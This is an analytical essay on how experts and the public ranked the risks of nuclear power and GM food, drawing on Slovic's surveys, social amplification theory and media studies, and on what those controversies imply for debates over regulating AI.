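# Expert and public risk rankings in the nuclear, GM food and AI controversies

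## The argument from precedent and the terms it uses

Nuclear power and genetically modified (GM) food are the two standard examples of technologies that most specialists considered fairly safe but much of the public did not. Reactors began supplying electricity in the 1950s. GM crops, whose genes scientists have altered in the laboratory, reached farms in the 1990s. Both met organised opposition and strict regulation in many countries. Their defenders have complained ever since that politicians listened to frightened voters instead of scientists.

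People who argue about artificial intelligence have drawn on the histories of the nuclear and GM food controversies since at least 2018. One way they use them is the argument from precedent, which goes as follows. News organisations concentrate on present harms, meaning the harms AI already causes, such as fraud, discrimination, deepfakes and privacy violations. Many AI experts fear existential risk, meaning the risk of human extinction or of an equally permanent loss of humanity's future. Lawmakers follow the news and voters, so they regulate present harms and neglect existential risk.

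### Five claims

Spelled out, the argument makes five claims:

1. Experts and the public ranked the risks of nuclear power and GM food differently.
2. News coverage caused much of that difference.
3. Policy followed the public.
4. AI shows the same gap, because the news gives existential risk too little weight.
5. This gap explains AI regulation so far.

Evidence for one of these claims is not evidence for the next. In American surveys of the 1970s, laypeople ranked nuclear power at or near the top of a list of thirty hazards, while experts ranked it twentieth, but different values could explain such a gap as easily as newspaper coverage could.

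By 1999 the British row over GM food had become so heated that Jack Cunningham, a cabinet minister, accused the media of "mass hysteria", according to FoodNavigator's *Is the stigma of ‘frankenfood’ lifting?* (2022). Other factors also contributed to the row. Mad cow disease had already frightened shoppers, the then Prince Charles had written to the prime minister against GM food, and Greenpeace and the Soil Association were campaigning against it.

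FoodNavigator's *From lab meat to vertical farming* (2019) reports that David Green, director of a farming group, the US Sustainability Alliance, told a London conference that Europe's leaders had failed to back scientific opinion when the public turned against GM crops. Green speaks for an interested party, but the European Union's de facto moratorium on new GM crops, which began in 1999, is consistent with his account.

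The two AI claims are more plausible than they may first look because they don't depend on foolishness or inaccurate reporting. Legislators have limited time. Lawyers can draft clauses against deepfakes and biased hiring tools, whose victims can testify, while extinction has no victims yet. Even accurate reporting of past events could therefore tilt a legislature towards present harms. But showing that the gap explains the laws requires evidence that different coverage would have produced different laws. The same statutes might instead result from company lobbying, existing privacy and consumer law, or lawmakers' own judgement that extinction is unlikely.

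Experts were also less worried than the public about reactors and GM crops, whereas the premise of the AI argument is that experts are more worried. Anyone who thinks governments should have deferred to experts about nuclear power, and so regulated it less, would by the same principle have to accept more regulation of AI if that premise is true. But voters rate existential risk from AI as more likely than experts do, so the public is not obviously complacent.

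### What people take from the two cases

None of the writers below defends all five claims. Each takes the part of the history that serves a purpose, and the purposes conflict.

One group argues that fear holds back useful technology. The venture capitalist Andreessen (2023), in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, wrote that opponents of civilian nuclear power invented the precautionary principle, roughly the rule that a new technology should wait until its makers can show it is safe. Andreessen called the result perhaps the worst mistake Western society had made in his lifetime, and added that any slowing of AI will cause deaths. The computer scientist Andrew Ng drew the same parallel in a letter, *How Anti-AI Propaganda Hurts the Public* (2026). In Ng's account, overblown fear stifled nuclear power and led to millions of premature deaths from air pollution from other energy sources. Ng blames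 oil companies for spreading the fear. Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chip maker Nvidia, makes a similar complaint without the historical parallel. In July 2026 Huang warned Washington against letting "science fiction" fears drive AI policy, Axios' *Nvidia CEO to Washington* (2026) reported.

The nuclear half of this lesson is open to dispute. In a reply to Andreessen, the economist Quiggin (2023) pointed out that new reactors had barely kept pace with closures, while solar power was adding around 400 gigawatts a year, almost as much as the world's total nuclear capacity. Solar grew because its costs plummeted, after generous early support from governments. Nuclear power's stagnation supports the warning about AI only to the extent that fear, rather than cost, caused it. Nuclear regulation is also not always remembered as a brake. An essay in The National Interest (2025) credits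 the 1954 revision of the US Atomic Energy Act with helping American firms to innovate and lead, and recommends similarly clear, centralised rules for AI. An article in Just Security uses Chernobyl to represent the kind of AI disaster that policy must prevent, but also opposes heavy regulation based on speculative fears.

Others take from GM food a lesson about how scientists should treat the public as much as about risk. Laursen's *Why a Top Scientist Thinks AI Could Face a Massive Public Backlash* (2018) reports that the physicist Jim Al-Khalili, then the incoming president of the British Science Association, said in September 2018 that AI could face a backlash like the one against GM. Al-Khalili repeated the warning the next year in the UK Government's *We're a global leader in AI* (2019) and asked for more transparency and public debate. On this reading, the scientists' mistake was to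 consult people too late. Promising too much can also do damage. The Royal Society's *The stories we all tell about technology* (2017) cites an American official's 1954 claim that nuclear electricity would be too cheap to meter as an example of how long one description of a technology can last.

Al-Khalili's forecast has partly come true. An Ipsos survey in Britain found that AI had become a polarising subject, like GM crops and animal research. In the United States, local opposition blocked or delayed 20 proposed data centres worth $98 billion between April and June 2025, according to Fortune's *Anti-AI sentiment is rising and it's starting to turn violent* (2026). Residents objected over electricity bills, water and the strain on power grids.

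People who want AI slowed down read the same record with approval, or at least with interest. *Let's think about slowing down AI* (Grace, 2022) addressed readers who feared extinction but assumed that nobody could hold back so profitable a technology. Grace listed valuable technologies that concern about safety or ethics appears to have slowed drastically, including nuclear energy, genetically modified food, human cloning and a good deal of medical research. Grace guessed from this that economic forces are weaker than people think. The argument depends very little on the five claims. It depends on the restraint having happened, and it holds even if the caution was excessive, as Grace allows it probably often was.

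Commenters on the essay argued about how far the GM case applies to AI. One noted that public feeling against GM food was probably weaker than public feeling about climate change, yet governments held back GM food. The suggested reason was that fossil fuels were entrenched and are slow and expensive to replace everywhere, whereas governments could restrict a new kind of crop at little immediate cost. The most advanced AI had likewise not yet been built in 2022, though the companies building it already had money and investors. They now have much more of both, which weakens the comparison with GM food.

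The fullest treatment is Harrison's *Go Mobilize* (2023), which draws on 70 to 80 hours of research into the history of GM crops and a survey of six historians to advise groups that want a pause in AI development. Harrison, who has joined several AI protests, chose GM food because its opponents won without a disaster to point to. They also won against rich companies, but they had allies in government, notably in Green parties, and each European country could set its own rules without a treaty. AI protesters had few such allies in 2023, so Harrison judged a pause unlikely in the short run. Another difference relevant to the argument from precedent is that GM campaigners warned of near-term damage to health and ecosystems, while AI protest groups mostly warn about the future.

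The remaining dispute is over which AI risks deserve regulation. In 2023 a series of public statements compared AI with pandemics and nuclear war. The Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), which studies the social effects of AI, responded that regulators should focus on transparency, accountability and exploitative labour practices. Popular Science's *Big Tech’s latest AI doomsday warning might be more of the same* reported both this response and the view of Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, the organisation behind the extinction statement. Hendrycks said it would be reckless either to ignore present harms or to attend only to them. Khlaaf (2023), in *How AI Can Be Regulated Like Nuclear Energy*, called the extinction risk hypothetical and unproven but still thought nuclear safety regulation a good model for AI. Sam Altman of OpenAI cited a different nuclear precedent,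 the International Atomic Energy Agency, when he testified to the US Senate in May 2023. Röhrlich's *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory* examines that comparison.

Ng disagrees with the argument from precedent about whether existential risk gets too little news coverage. In a written statement to the US Senate, Ng said that the media amplify sensational claims about hypothetical AI harms and give little attention to balanced accounts of actual risks. Ng's 2026 letter also cites a British study of campaign messages in which extinction largely failed to alarm people, while warfare, the environment, job loss and harm to children alarmed them more. Both observations could be true, since a topic can get a lot of coverage and still persuade few people.

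### Ranking and level

Much of the confusion in this debate comes from treating two measurements as one. A group's *risk ranking* is the order in which it places hazards, from most to least serious. Its *risk level* for a hazard is how likely or how harmful it thinks that hazard is, regardless of its rank. In an invented example, two groups score three AI hazards from 0 to 100.

| Hazard | Public | Experts |
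| --- | --- | --- |
| Fraud using AI | 80 | 30 |
| Job loss | 70 | 20 |
| Human extinction | 50 | 40 |

In this table, the public scores every hazard higher than experts do, including extinction, but experts rank extinction first and the public ranks it last. It would therefore be accurate to report either that the public worries more about extinction than experts do or that the public gives it a lower priority. The finding that voters rate existential risk as more likely than experts do concerns how high each group rates the risk, so it neither supports nor refutes a claim about how they rank it against other hazards. Testing that claim requires a survey that asks both groups to compare the same hazards.

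### Equal deaths and unequal risks

Two people can also agree on every fact and still rank hazards differently. Suppose a common pollutant kills 1,000 people every year, and a rare kind of accident has a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of killing 10 million. The accident's expected yearly deaths are 10,000,000 ÷ 10,000 = 1,000, the same as the pollutant's. Over a century, the pollutant is certain to kill 100,000 people, while the accident has about a 99% chance of never happening.

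An analyst who counts only expected deaths would rate the two as equal. One simple way to give worst cases more than proportional weight is to raise the number of deaths in a year to a power slightly above one before multiplying by the probability. With a power of 1.1, the pollutant scores about 2,000 and the accident about 5,000, so the accident is worse. With a power of 0.9, the order reverses, and the pollutant scores about 500 against 200, although the estimates of deaths and probability are unchanged. In general, the accident's score divided by the pollutant's is 10 to the power 4(*a* − 1), where *a* is the chosen power. Toxicologists and engineers can't discover the right value of *a*, because it expresses how much a person minds a catastrophe.

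Kasperson, Renn and colleagues (1988), in *The Social Amplification of Risk*, criticised the technical definition of risk as probability multiplied by harm because it assumes that society should be indifferent between a frequent small loss and a rare large one with the same expected value. They wrote that most people also care whether a risk is voluntary, whether they can influence it and how familiar it is. Experts and the public can therefore rank risks differently even when both have their facts right.

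The example also shows the difference between catastrophic and existential risk, terms that AI surveys often use loosely. *Catastrophic risk* is the risk of very large harm that need not threaten humanity's survival, and each study sets its own threshold. Ten million deaths would be a catastrophe under a threshold of one million deaths, but not under a threshold of a tenth of humanity. They would not be an existential event, since humanity would survive and could recover. A 1 in 10,000 yearly chance of extinction implies about 800,000 expected deaths a year among the 8 billion people alive, and those who also count future generations estimate a far larger loss.

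### Who counts as an expert

Anyone who writes "experts say" has also chosen whom to count as an expert. A reactor engineer knows how a cooling system fails but may know nothing about how residents will fare in an evacuation. A plant geneticist and an ecologist can both claim expertise on GM crops and worry about different things. In AI, the word might cover people who publish machine-learning research, company executives, professional forecasters, or scholars of discrimination and labour. The experts Grace appeals to are machine-learning researchers who answered surveys. Ng, Hendrycks, Khlaaf and the researchers at DAIR could all appear on a panel of AI experts, but they disagree about whether extinction belongs on the agenda. A study that recruits from one of these groups may find a gap with the public that a study of another would not, so each result has to be reported with the study's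 definition of an expert.

The public's views also influence those of experts. Kasperson and colleagues describe how the US Environmental Protection Agency assessed ethylene dibromide, a pesticide, in 1984. Amid intense public concern about contaminated food and groundwater, the agency concentrated on those two routes of exposure, although it knew that leaded petrol was also a significant source. As a result, politicians and the press heard about contaminated food and water from the start, but nothing about exposure through the air.

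### How news could change a ranking

Two theories describe how coverage might produce the gap. The older one is *agenda-setting*, the idea that the amount of news coverage an issue gets changes how important people think it is. McCombs and Shaw (1972) proposed that readers judge an issue's importance from the length and placement of stories about it. Their evidence came from Chapel Hill, North Carolina, during one month of the 1968 presidential campaign. In a later overview, McCombs reports that the vast majority of comparisons between how the news and the public rank issues give correlations of +0.50 or better, where +1 is perfect agreement. Across the 1960s, the correlation between news magazine coverage and answers to Gallup's "most important problem" question was +0.78.

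McCombs takes these figures as a sign of substantial influence. They are suggestive, but editors also cover what readers already worry about, and wars and recessions affect both news coverage and public concern. Agenda-setting theory is also about how important people think an issue is, rather than how likely they think a harm is. A voter may learn from the news that AI fraud is the pressing issue and still think extinction is more likely than a computer scientist does.

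*Social amplification of risk* is a broader term. Kasperson and colleagues used it to explain why hazards that technical experts consider minor sometimes provoke enormous public reactions. They proposed that news media, campaigners, public agencies, friends and scientists all act as "stations" that strengthen or weaken a signal about a risk as they pass it on. People then respond, and their responses have further consequences. According to the paper, the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island reactor in Pennsylvania was unlikely to kill anyone through radiation, but it led to stricter regulation, more opposition to nuclear power and reduced operation of reactors worldwide. A train wreck that kills many people may cause less alarm than a small reactor accident, because people take the reactor accident as a sign that nobody fully understands or controls the system.

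This is a framework for asking questions, which Kasperson and colleagues called "fledgling". It does not establish that the news caused any particular fear, since the news media are one station among several. Kasperson and colleagues also refused to divide risk into a "true" quantity and a socially distorted one, so their theory gives little support for calling the public's view an error. The effect of press coverage is also unsettled. They suggested that a large volume of coverage can heighten fear whatever its content, but Harrison, looking at GM food, concluded that volume alone probably did not change opinion and that a hostile tone did.

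The theory also covers well-documented dangers that draw little public interest. Kasperson and colleagues called this *attenuation* and gave indoor radon, smoking and driving without a seat belt as examples. If AI experts are right to fear extinction and the news plays it down, then radon is a closer precedent for AI than the nuclear and GM disputes, which are examples of the opposite process.

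## How experts and laypeople ranked nuclear power

In the late 1970s the psychologists Paul Slovic, Baruch Fischhoff and Sarah Lichtenstein asked four groups of Americans to rate the risks of thirty activities and technologies. They published the results in 1979 as *Rating the Risks*. The study was small, but writers on risk still cite it as the standard evidence that experts and the public disagree about nuclear power.

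Three of the groups were laypeople from the Eugene area: 40 members of the League of Women Voters, a civic organisation; 30 college students; and 25 business and professional people from the Active Club, a service association. The psychologists picked 15 experts from around the country because they worked professionally on risk assessment, including a geographer, an economist, a lawyer and a biochemist. These experts assessed hazards in general and did not necessarily know much about reactors.

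### Thirty hazards in order

Participants judged the risk of dying from each of thirty items, across American society as a whole. Deaths from motor vehicles, for instance, included pedestrians and cyclists hit by drivers. Participants first put the items in order, then gave the least risky a score of 10 and scored the rest in proportion, so 12 meant 20% riskier and 200 meant twenty times as risky. The psychologists ranked the items by the geometric mean of each group's scores, which limits the influence of a few very high scores. The table below shows part of the results, with 1 as the riskiest of the thirty.

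| Hazard | Experts | League of Women Voters | Students | Active Club |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nuclear power | 20 | 1 | 1 | 8 |
| Motor vehicles | 1 | 2 | 5 | 3 |
| Handguns | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Smoking | 2 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Alcoholic drinks | 3 | 6 | 7 | 5 |
| Police work | 17 | 8 | 8 | 7 |
| Pesticides | 8 | 9 | 4 | 15 |
| Surgery | 5 | 10 | 11 | 9 |
| Mountain climbing | 29 | 15 | 22 | 12 |
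| Commercial aviation | 16 | 17 | 16 | 18 |
| Electric power (non-nuclear) | 9 | 18 | 19 | 19 |
| Swimming | 10 | 19 | 30 | 17 |
| X-rays | 7 | 22 | 17 | 24 |
| Vaccinations | 25 | 30 | 29 | 29 |

The League and the experts were 19 places apart on nuclear power, the widest gap between them on any item. They were also 15 places apart on X-rays, which the experts considered the more serious hazard, and 14 apart on mountain climbing. They agreed on most of the hazards that kill the most people. Across the full table, the rank correlation between the League and the experts is 0.59, where 1 would mean identical orders and 0 no relation, and it rises to 0.66 without nuclear power.

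The Active Club complicates the usual summary that "the public" feared nuclear power and experts did not. Its members ranked nuclear power eighth for risk, behind fire fighting and police work. This was closer to the experts' view of nuclear power than the League's ranking was, but the club's ranking as a whole, which had a correlation of 0.54 with the experts', was slightly further from theirs than the League's.

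These scores also don't measure how large anyone thought a risk was in absolute terms, because each participant started from the item he or she considered least risky. For the experts as a group that was skiing, and for the League it was vaccination. A score of 100 could therefore stand for quite different numbers of deaths for an expert and a League member. The study compares risk rankings, and ratios between hazards within a group.

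### Risk scores and yearly deaths

To find out what people meant by "risky", the psychologists compared the scores with the best technical estimates of yearly deaths, which they could find for 25 of the 30 items. The estimates for handguns and commercial flights were counts of known victims, while those for nuclear and fossil-fuel power were uncertain inferences about processes that nobody fully understood.

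The experts seem to have treated "risk" as meaning yearly deaths. Their risk scores had a correlation of 0.92 with estimated yearly deaths, compared with about 0.5 to 0.6 for the three lay groups. Squaring these correlations shows that deaths can account for about 85% of the variation in the experts' scores and 25% to 36% of the variation in the laypeople's.

*Behavioral Decision Theory Perspectives on Protective Behavior* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1985) reported that when laypeople were asked directly to estimate yearly deaths, their answers bore some resemblance to the technical estimates. But their risk scores did not closely follow even their own estimates of deaths. Nuclear power was the extreme case, where the League and the students gave the highest risk score of the thirty hazards and the lowest number of deaths in an ordinary year. These results give a reason to doubt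 that laypeople were judging risk by yearly deaths, as the experts were, and just didn't know the figures.

### An ordinary year and a disastrous one

The psychologists had also asked respondents how many times more people each hazard would kill if next year were disastrous. Multiplying that answer by a respondent's estimate for an ordinary year gives the number of deaths they expected in a disastrous one. For most of the thirty hazards, respondents expected a disastrous year to be not much worse than an ordinary one. But for nuclear power, almost 40% expected more than 10,000 deaths in a disastrous year, and more than a quarter expected at least 100,000.

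The official American estimate was far lower. In 1975 the Reactor Safety Study, a large analysis for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, had concluded that the worst credible accident, in the worst weather and near the densest population, would promptly kill 3,300 people. With 100 reactors operating, it put the chance of such an accident in the following year at about 1 in 2,000,000. The figure of 3,300 excludes deaths from cancer years later, which some respondents may have had in mind.

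So most of these laypeople did not think reactors were killing many people, but they feared a rare catastrophe. *Rating the Risks* concluded that this potential for disaster explained much or all of the mismatch between nuclear power's risk score and its yearly deaths.

Opponents of nuclear power differed from the Reactor Safety Study more on how often a catastrophic accident would happen than on how many people it would kill. *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) reported that opponents imagined a serious accident, likely within their own lifetimes, that could kill hundreds of thousands or millions of people. If an accident at the low end of that range killed 100,000 people every 50 years, it would average 2,000 deaths a year. The Reactor Safety Study's worst accident, with 3,300 deaths once every 2,000,000 years, averages less than 0.002 deaths a year. The first average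 is about 1.2 million times the second, with a factor of 30 coming from the death toll and a factor of 40,000 from the frequency.

The dispute was therefore unlike the example of the pollutant and the rare accident in section 1, where everyone accepted the same numbers. Many committed opponents of nuclear power, whatever they felt about mass deaths, were making a forecast that the engineers thought wildly wrong.

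There were also reasons to doubt the engineers' estimate. A review committee told the Nuclear Regulatory Commission in 1978 that it was certain the study had understated its margins of error, though it couldn't tell by how much. John Holdren, a critic of nuclear power, had argued in 1976 that reactors are so complex that the chance of a serious mistake in the safety analysis far exceeds the tiny accident probability it produces. For example, if there is a 10% chance that the analysis is badly wrong, and the yearly chance of the worst accident is really 1 in 10,000 in that case, that possibility alone contributes a yearly chance of 1 in 100,000, which is twenty times the published figure. This is still only a two-thousandth of the chance implied by the opponents' forecast of one accident every 50 years. Holdren's argument therefore undermines the precision of the official figure, but it doesn't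 bring the risk close to the opponents' forecast unless one assumes much larger errors.

There was some evidence that experts make the kind of error Holdren had in mind. Safety analysts often use a fault tree, a diagram of the ways in which a system can fail. The same psychologists gave 16 professional car mechanics a fault tree for a car that won't start, after removing the branches for the starter, the ignition and mischief. The mechanics attributed 21.5% of failures to "all other problems". Mechanics who saw the whole tree had attributed 44% to the missing branches and "other" together, so those who saw the shortened tree accounted for only about half of the failures it left out. The Browns Ferry nuclear plant in Alabama had provided another example. The cables for five emergency cooling systems ran close together there, and a single fire damaged all five. An analyst who treats such systems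 as independent will multiply five small probabilities together and greatly underestimate the chance that all five fail.

Engineers also tended to count only average deaths, which Kasperson and colleagues criticised. *The Epistemology of Technological Risk* quotes a typical statement from 1985 that a meltdown that kills 50,000 people, with a probability of 1 in 100 million per reactor each year, contributes only about 2% of the average harm from reactor accidents.

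### Deriving dread and unknown risk

Disaster potential explained nuclear power's place in the ranking but explained little about the other hazards, because few of them can cause a disaster. The psychologists therefore asked all four groups to rate each hazard on nine further characteristics: whether people face the risk voluntarily, whether its effects are immediate, whether the people exposed understand it, whether scientists understand it, whether those exposed can control it, whether it is new, whether it kills many people at once, whether people dread it and whether a mishap is likely to be fatal.

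The four groups gave similar answers. Experts and laypeople agreed that nuclear power's risks were involuntary, dreaded and potentially catastrophic, and it scored at or near the bad end of every scale. But the experts' risk scores were unrelated to any of the nine characteristics. The League's and the students' risk scores, by contrast, could be predicted almost perfectly from their ratings of dread and lethality and their estimates of deaths in ordinary and disastrous years.

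Nine characteristics are awkward to work with, and many of them go together. People tend to see voluntary risks as controllable and well understood, for example. A standard statistical method, principal components analysis, reduces the nine to a smaller number of factors:

1. Average each group's ratings, which gives a table with thirty rows (the hazards) and nine columns (the characteristics).
2. Put every column on the same scale, with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, and calculate the correlation between each pair of columns.
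3. Find the weighted sum of the nine columns that varies most from hazard to hazard, under the rule that the squares of the weights add up to one. Then find the weighted sum that captures most of the remaining variation and is uncorrelated with the one already found.
4. Rotate these sums so that, as far as possible, each characteristic counts heavily towards one factor and lightly towards the other.
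5. Calculate each hazard's score on each factor and plot the hazards on a chart.

An example with only two characteristics shows why this works. Suppose ratings of dread and catastrophic potential each have a variance of 1, for a total of 2, and a correlation of 0.8. Multiplying each rating by 1/√2 and adding the results gives a single score with a variance of 1 + 0.8 = 1.8. This score captures 90% of the total variance between hazards on the two ratings.

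For the thirty hazards, two factors were enough to represent the nine characteristics, and they looked the same in all four groups. Slovic and his co-authors later repeated the study with 18 characteristics and a much longer list of hazards, and reported three factors. *Dread risk* combines dread itself with a lack of control, fatal and catastrophic consequences, unfair distribution, involuntary exposure and danger to future generations. *Unknown risk* combines effects that people can't observe, delayed harm, novelty, and ignorance among both scientists and those exposed. The third factor was the number of people exposed. Factor analysis only finds which ratings move together, so the researchers choose the names.

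On the resulting chart, nuclear reactor accidents are near the high end for dread and in the upper half for unknown risk. Diagnostic X-rays are also in the upper half for unknown risk but on the low-dread side. Car accidents are near the bottom for unknown risk, because people know how they kill, and closer to the middle for dread. Since people dread X-rays much less than reactor accidents, fear of radiation as such can't explain the dread of reactors. Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein suggested in *Facts vs. Fears* that people associate reactors, but not hospital X-ray machines, with nuclear weapons.

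Laypeople's risk scores rose strongly with dread, moderately with the number of people exposed, and hardly at all with unknown risk. People also wanted stricter regulation of the hazards they dreaded more. Unknown risk, however, together with dread, predicted how far people would treat an accident as a warning of worse to come, which is the signal that the theory of social amplification describes.

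The correlation between dread and high risk scores doesn't prove that dread causes them. People who have already decided that reactors are dangerous, perhaps for political reasons, may well tick "dread" as another way of saying so. But in 1985, about a decade before the European row over GM food, Slovic and colleagues used the theory to make one forecast. They noted that recombinant DNA technology, the laboratory technique behind GM crops, shared several of the characteristics that made nuclear power so hard to manage, and wrote that it could meet similar opposition if it ever caught the public's attention. This supports the theory, although a conditional forecast is difficult to get wrong, and the ratings alone could not have predicted which countries would object.

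### Objections to the contrast

Few studies have tested the well-known claim that experts and laypeople judge risk differently. Rowe and Wright (2001), in *Differences in expert and lay judgements of risk*, found only nine empirical studies that compared the two groups. They concluded that there was little evidence that experts judge risk either differently from the public or more accurately. The early studies had weak methods. In the more recent ones, the experts differed from the laypeople in social background as well as knowledge, so researchers could not tell which of the two affected their judgements.

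Risk ratings can differ greatly by race and gender. *Gender, Race, and Perception of Risks* reports a national survey of 1,275 white and 217 non-white Americans in which white men rated environmental health risks much lower than everyone else did. Non-white men's ratings were similar to non-white women's. A panel of mostly white, male engineers would therefore probably give lower ratings than a chapter of the League of Women Voters, even if the engineers' training had taught them nothing about risk.

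There was even less evidence that experts are more accurate. Wright, Bolger and Rowe (2002), in *An Empirical Test of the Relative Validity of Expert and Lay Judgments*, knew of only one earlier test, also by Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein. It used a mixed group of 15 experts and convenience samples of laypeople. Wright and his co-authors ran a new test with insurance underwriters, who price risks for a living, and university students. Both groups ranked potentially lethal events quite well, and the researchers asked whether it is sensible to assume that professional risk assessors are better at this. The result is not direct evidence about reactors, since underwriters have no special knowledge of them, though most of the 1979 panel had none either.

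Experts also disagreed among themselves. Barke and Jenkins-Smith (1993), in *Politics and Scientific Expertise*, surveyed 1,011 scientists and engineers about nuclear power and nuclear waste. Life scientists saw greater risks than physicists, chemists and engineers did. Whatever their field, people at universities and in state and local government rated the risks higher than people who worked as business consultants, for federal bodies or in private laboratories. The survey can't establish whether jobs change people's opinions or people choose jobs that suit their opinions.

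Jenkins-Smith, Espey and colleagues (1991), in *Perceptions of Risk in the Management of Nuclear Wastes*, surveyed random samples of scientists, Sierra Club members, business associations, state legislators and ordinary households in Colorado and New Mexico. Surveys like this could have provided much stronger evidence about the contrast between experts and laypeople, because random samples let a researcher estimate what scientists as a group believe, at least in those two states. A researcher can't make that estimate from fifteen people whom three psychologists selected, however well those people represent the profession.

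The Swedish psychologist Lennart Sjöberg sharply criticised the dread-and-unknown studies. In *Myths of the Psychometric Paradigm and how they can misinform risk communication* (2006), he argued that researchers had repeated these studies many times with the same misleading method, so the repetitions proved little. He concluded from several decades of work that novelty has little effect on people's judgements of risk, that researchers had measured dread badly, and that the model leaves most of the variation in perceived risk unexplained.

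That last complaint can be true alongside the "almost perfect" prediction in the 1979 study, because the study used group averages, and averaging reduces the effect of disagreements between individuals. Suppose that 40 people rate a set of hazards for dread and for risk. Each rating is the sum of a component that everyone shares, with a variance of 1, and a personal component, independent for each rating, with a variance of 3. Across individual answers, the correlation between dread and risk is 1 ÷ (1 + 3) = 0.25. In the averages of all 40 people, the personal variance shrinks to 3 ÷ 40 = 0.075, and the correlation rises to 1 ÷ 1.075, or about 0.93. Averages are suitable for studying how a whole group ranks hazards, but they are a poor guide to why one voter opposes a power station and another does not.

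Sjöberg also disputed that experts think about risk in a special way. Sjöberg wrote that experts generally show the same level and structure of perceived risk as everyone else, except that they judge the risks they are responsible for managing to be drastically smaller than the public does. A 1994 study by Sjöberg and Drottz-Sjöberg is an example. According to CARISMAND's *The difference in perceptions of risk between experts and non-experts* (2018), a summary from a European research project on disasters, specialists in nuclear waste and radiation rated every hazard of nuclear technology as low but rated radon, a natural radioactive gas, as high as the public did.

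American findings are similar on nuclear power but differ on radon. *The perception gap* (Slovic, 2012) summarized surveys from the United States and elsewhere after the Fukushima accident. The public still rated nuclear power and nuclear waste as high risks, and medical X-rays and radon as much lower. Most radiation experts rated nuclear power and waste lower than the public did, and X-rays and radon higher. For nuclear power and X-rays, this matches the 1979 pattern, this time with experts who specialized in radiation.

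The gap between nuclear specialists and the public therefore appears to be real. The evidence is much weaker for the broader claim that experts in general rank hazards by counting deaths while laypeople respond to dread. The people who manage nuclear waste, Sjöberg's exception, may rate its risk low because they know more about it or because they would find it hard to do the job if they thought otherwise, and ratings alone can't separate these explanations.

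### Richer judgement or plain error

Slovic defended lay judgement because it considers more than the number of deaths. Slovic and colleagues called the public's model of risk "much richer than that held by most technical experts", since it includes catastrophic potential, dread and the threat to future generations. In *Perception of risk* (1987), an overview for the journal *Science*, Slovic found "wisdom as well as error" in public attitudes and warned that well-intended policies may fail if officials don't understand how people think about risk. In *Trust, emotion, sex, politics, and science* (1999), Slovic went further and argued that danger is real but risk is "socially constructed", because anyone who assesses it has to mix science with judgement.

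The legal scholar Cass Sunstein disagreed in *The Laws of Fear* (2001), a review essay on Slovic's work. He concluded that people make many mistakes when thinking about risk, and that sensible law will follow statistical evidence rather than ordinary people.

There is good evidence that laypeople misjudge how often different things kill people, and Slovic's own team collected much of it. Slovic and colleagues reported that laypeople who estimated the yearly deaths from 41 causes thought accidents killed as many Americans as diseases did, when diseases killed about 15 times as many. They also judged homicide to be about as common a cause of death as stroke, which was 11 times as common. In general, they overestimated rare, dramatic causes and underestimated common, undramatic ones. The team attributed this to the *availability heuristic*, the habit of judging how often something happens by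 how easily examples come to mind. A nuclear disaster is easy to imagine, so the team suggested that even an engineer who lists the unlikely ways buried waste could leak may leave an audience more worried than before.

But experts also make mistakes when they have to rely on judgement instead of data. In another study the team cites, seven internationally known engineers predicted how high an embankment could be built before the clay under it failed. Each gave a range meant to have a 50% chance of containing the answer, but none of the seven ranges contained it. Slovic and colleagues therefore declined to say whether supporters or opponents of nuclear power had the more accurate view of its overall risk.

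Sunstein's principle works well for hazards like stroke, where there are statistics to follow. In 1979 there were hardly any statistics on reactor disasters, only models. The principle also helps less with the parts of lay judgement that aren't estimates. Someone who objects to a risk because a power station's neighbours never agreed to it, or because the waste will outlast the people who benefited, has made no statistical error. Dread, as the psychologists measured it, combines such objections with beliefs about how likely a catastrophe is and how many people it would kill, and those beliefs can be wrong. The League members' ranking of nuclear power as the greatest risk reflects both, and none of these studies tested how the members would have ranked it if they had first accepted the engineers' probabilities.

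People's views of nuclear power also depend on the benefits they see in it. Opponents saw little benefit because they thought other energy sources were adequate or could be made so by conservation, whereas patients can see the benefit of an X-ray. Slovic and colleagues therefore expected campaigns about reactor safety to change few minds, and thought that convincing evidence of nuclear power's benefits, perhaps during an energy shortage, might persuade more people. They also thought it useless to tell people that living near a nuclear plant is as risky as driving an extra three miles, because many find the comparison ludicrous. They considered comparisons between sources of radiation more promising. In 2012 Slovic still recommended comparisons to reduce fear, but added that differences in knowledge do not explain the gap between experts and laypeople in any simple way.

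## News coverage, accidents and nuclear policy

Few of the laypeople who feared a reactor catastrophe in the 1970s had first-hand experience of reactors. They had learned about the danger from other people, and news organisations were an obvious source. It is harder to show that the news changed people's minds, because the events that dominated coverage, above all the accidents at Three Mile Island in 1979, Chernobyl in 1986 and Fukushima in 2011, might have alarmed people however journalists had reported them.

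### Coverage and opinion

Rothman and Lichter (1987), two American political scientists, made the most direct accusation against journalists. In *Elite Ideology and Risk Perception in Nuclear Energy Policy*, they argued that journalists' political views influenced their coverage of nuclear energy, and that this coverage was partly why the public misunderstood what scientists thought. They drew on surveys of scientists and journalists, an analysis of news stories, and data on what the public believed scientists thought. Of the 741 scientists who replied, 89% wanted nuclear development to continue, as did 95% of those in energy-related fields. The project also surveyed nuclear power decision makers, including bankers, insurers and regulators, according to the Cato Institute's *Nuclear power decision makers speak*.

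The claim about misunderstanding is plausible, since most people rely on others' accounts of what energy scientists think. But surveys like these can't show that biased stories caused the mistake. People who already distrusted nuclear power may have assumed that scientists agreed with them. A scientist can also want development to continue without rating the risk as low, because cheap electricity may seem worth a serious risk. Politics may also influence people other than journalists. Plutzer et al. (1998), in *Ideology and Elites Perceptions of the Safety of New Technologies*, noted that research from several traditions traces elite opinion on nuclear energy and genetic engineering mainly to political ideology.

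In the early 1980s the sociologist Allan Mazur proposed that the amount of coverage matters more than its slant, and that opposition to a technology rises when coverage of it increases, even if the stories are balanced. Gutteling, in *Mazur's hypothesis on technology controversy and media*, pointed out that Mazur had measured the public's reaction only indirectly, for example by the size of demonstrations in a given year. Large demonstrations also attract reporters, so that measure can't show whether the coverage or the opposition came first.

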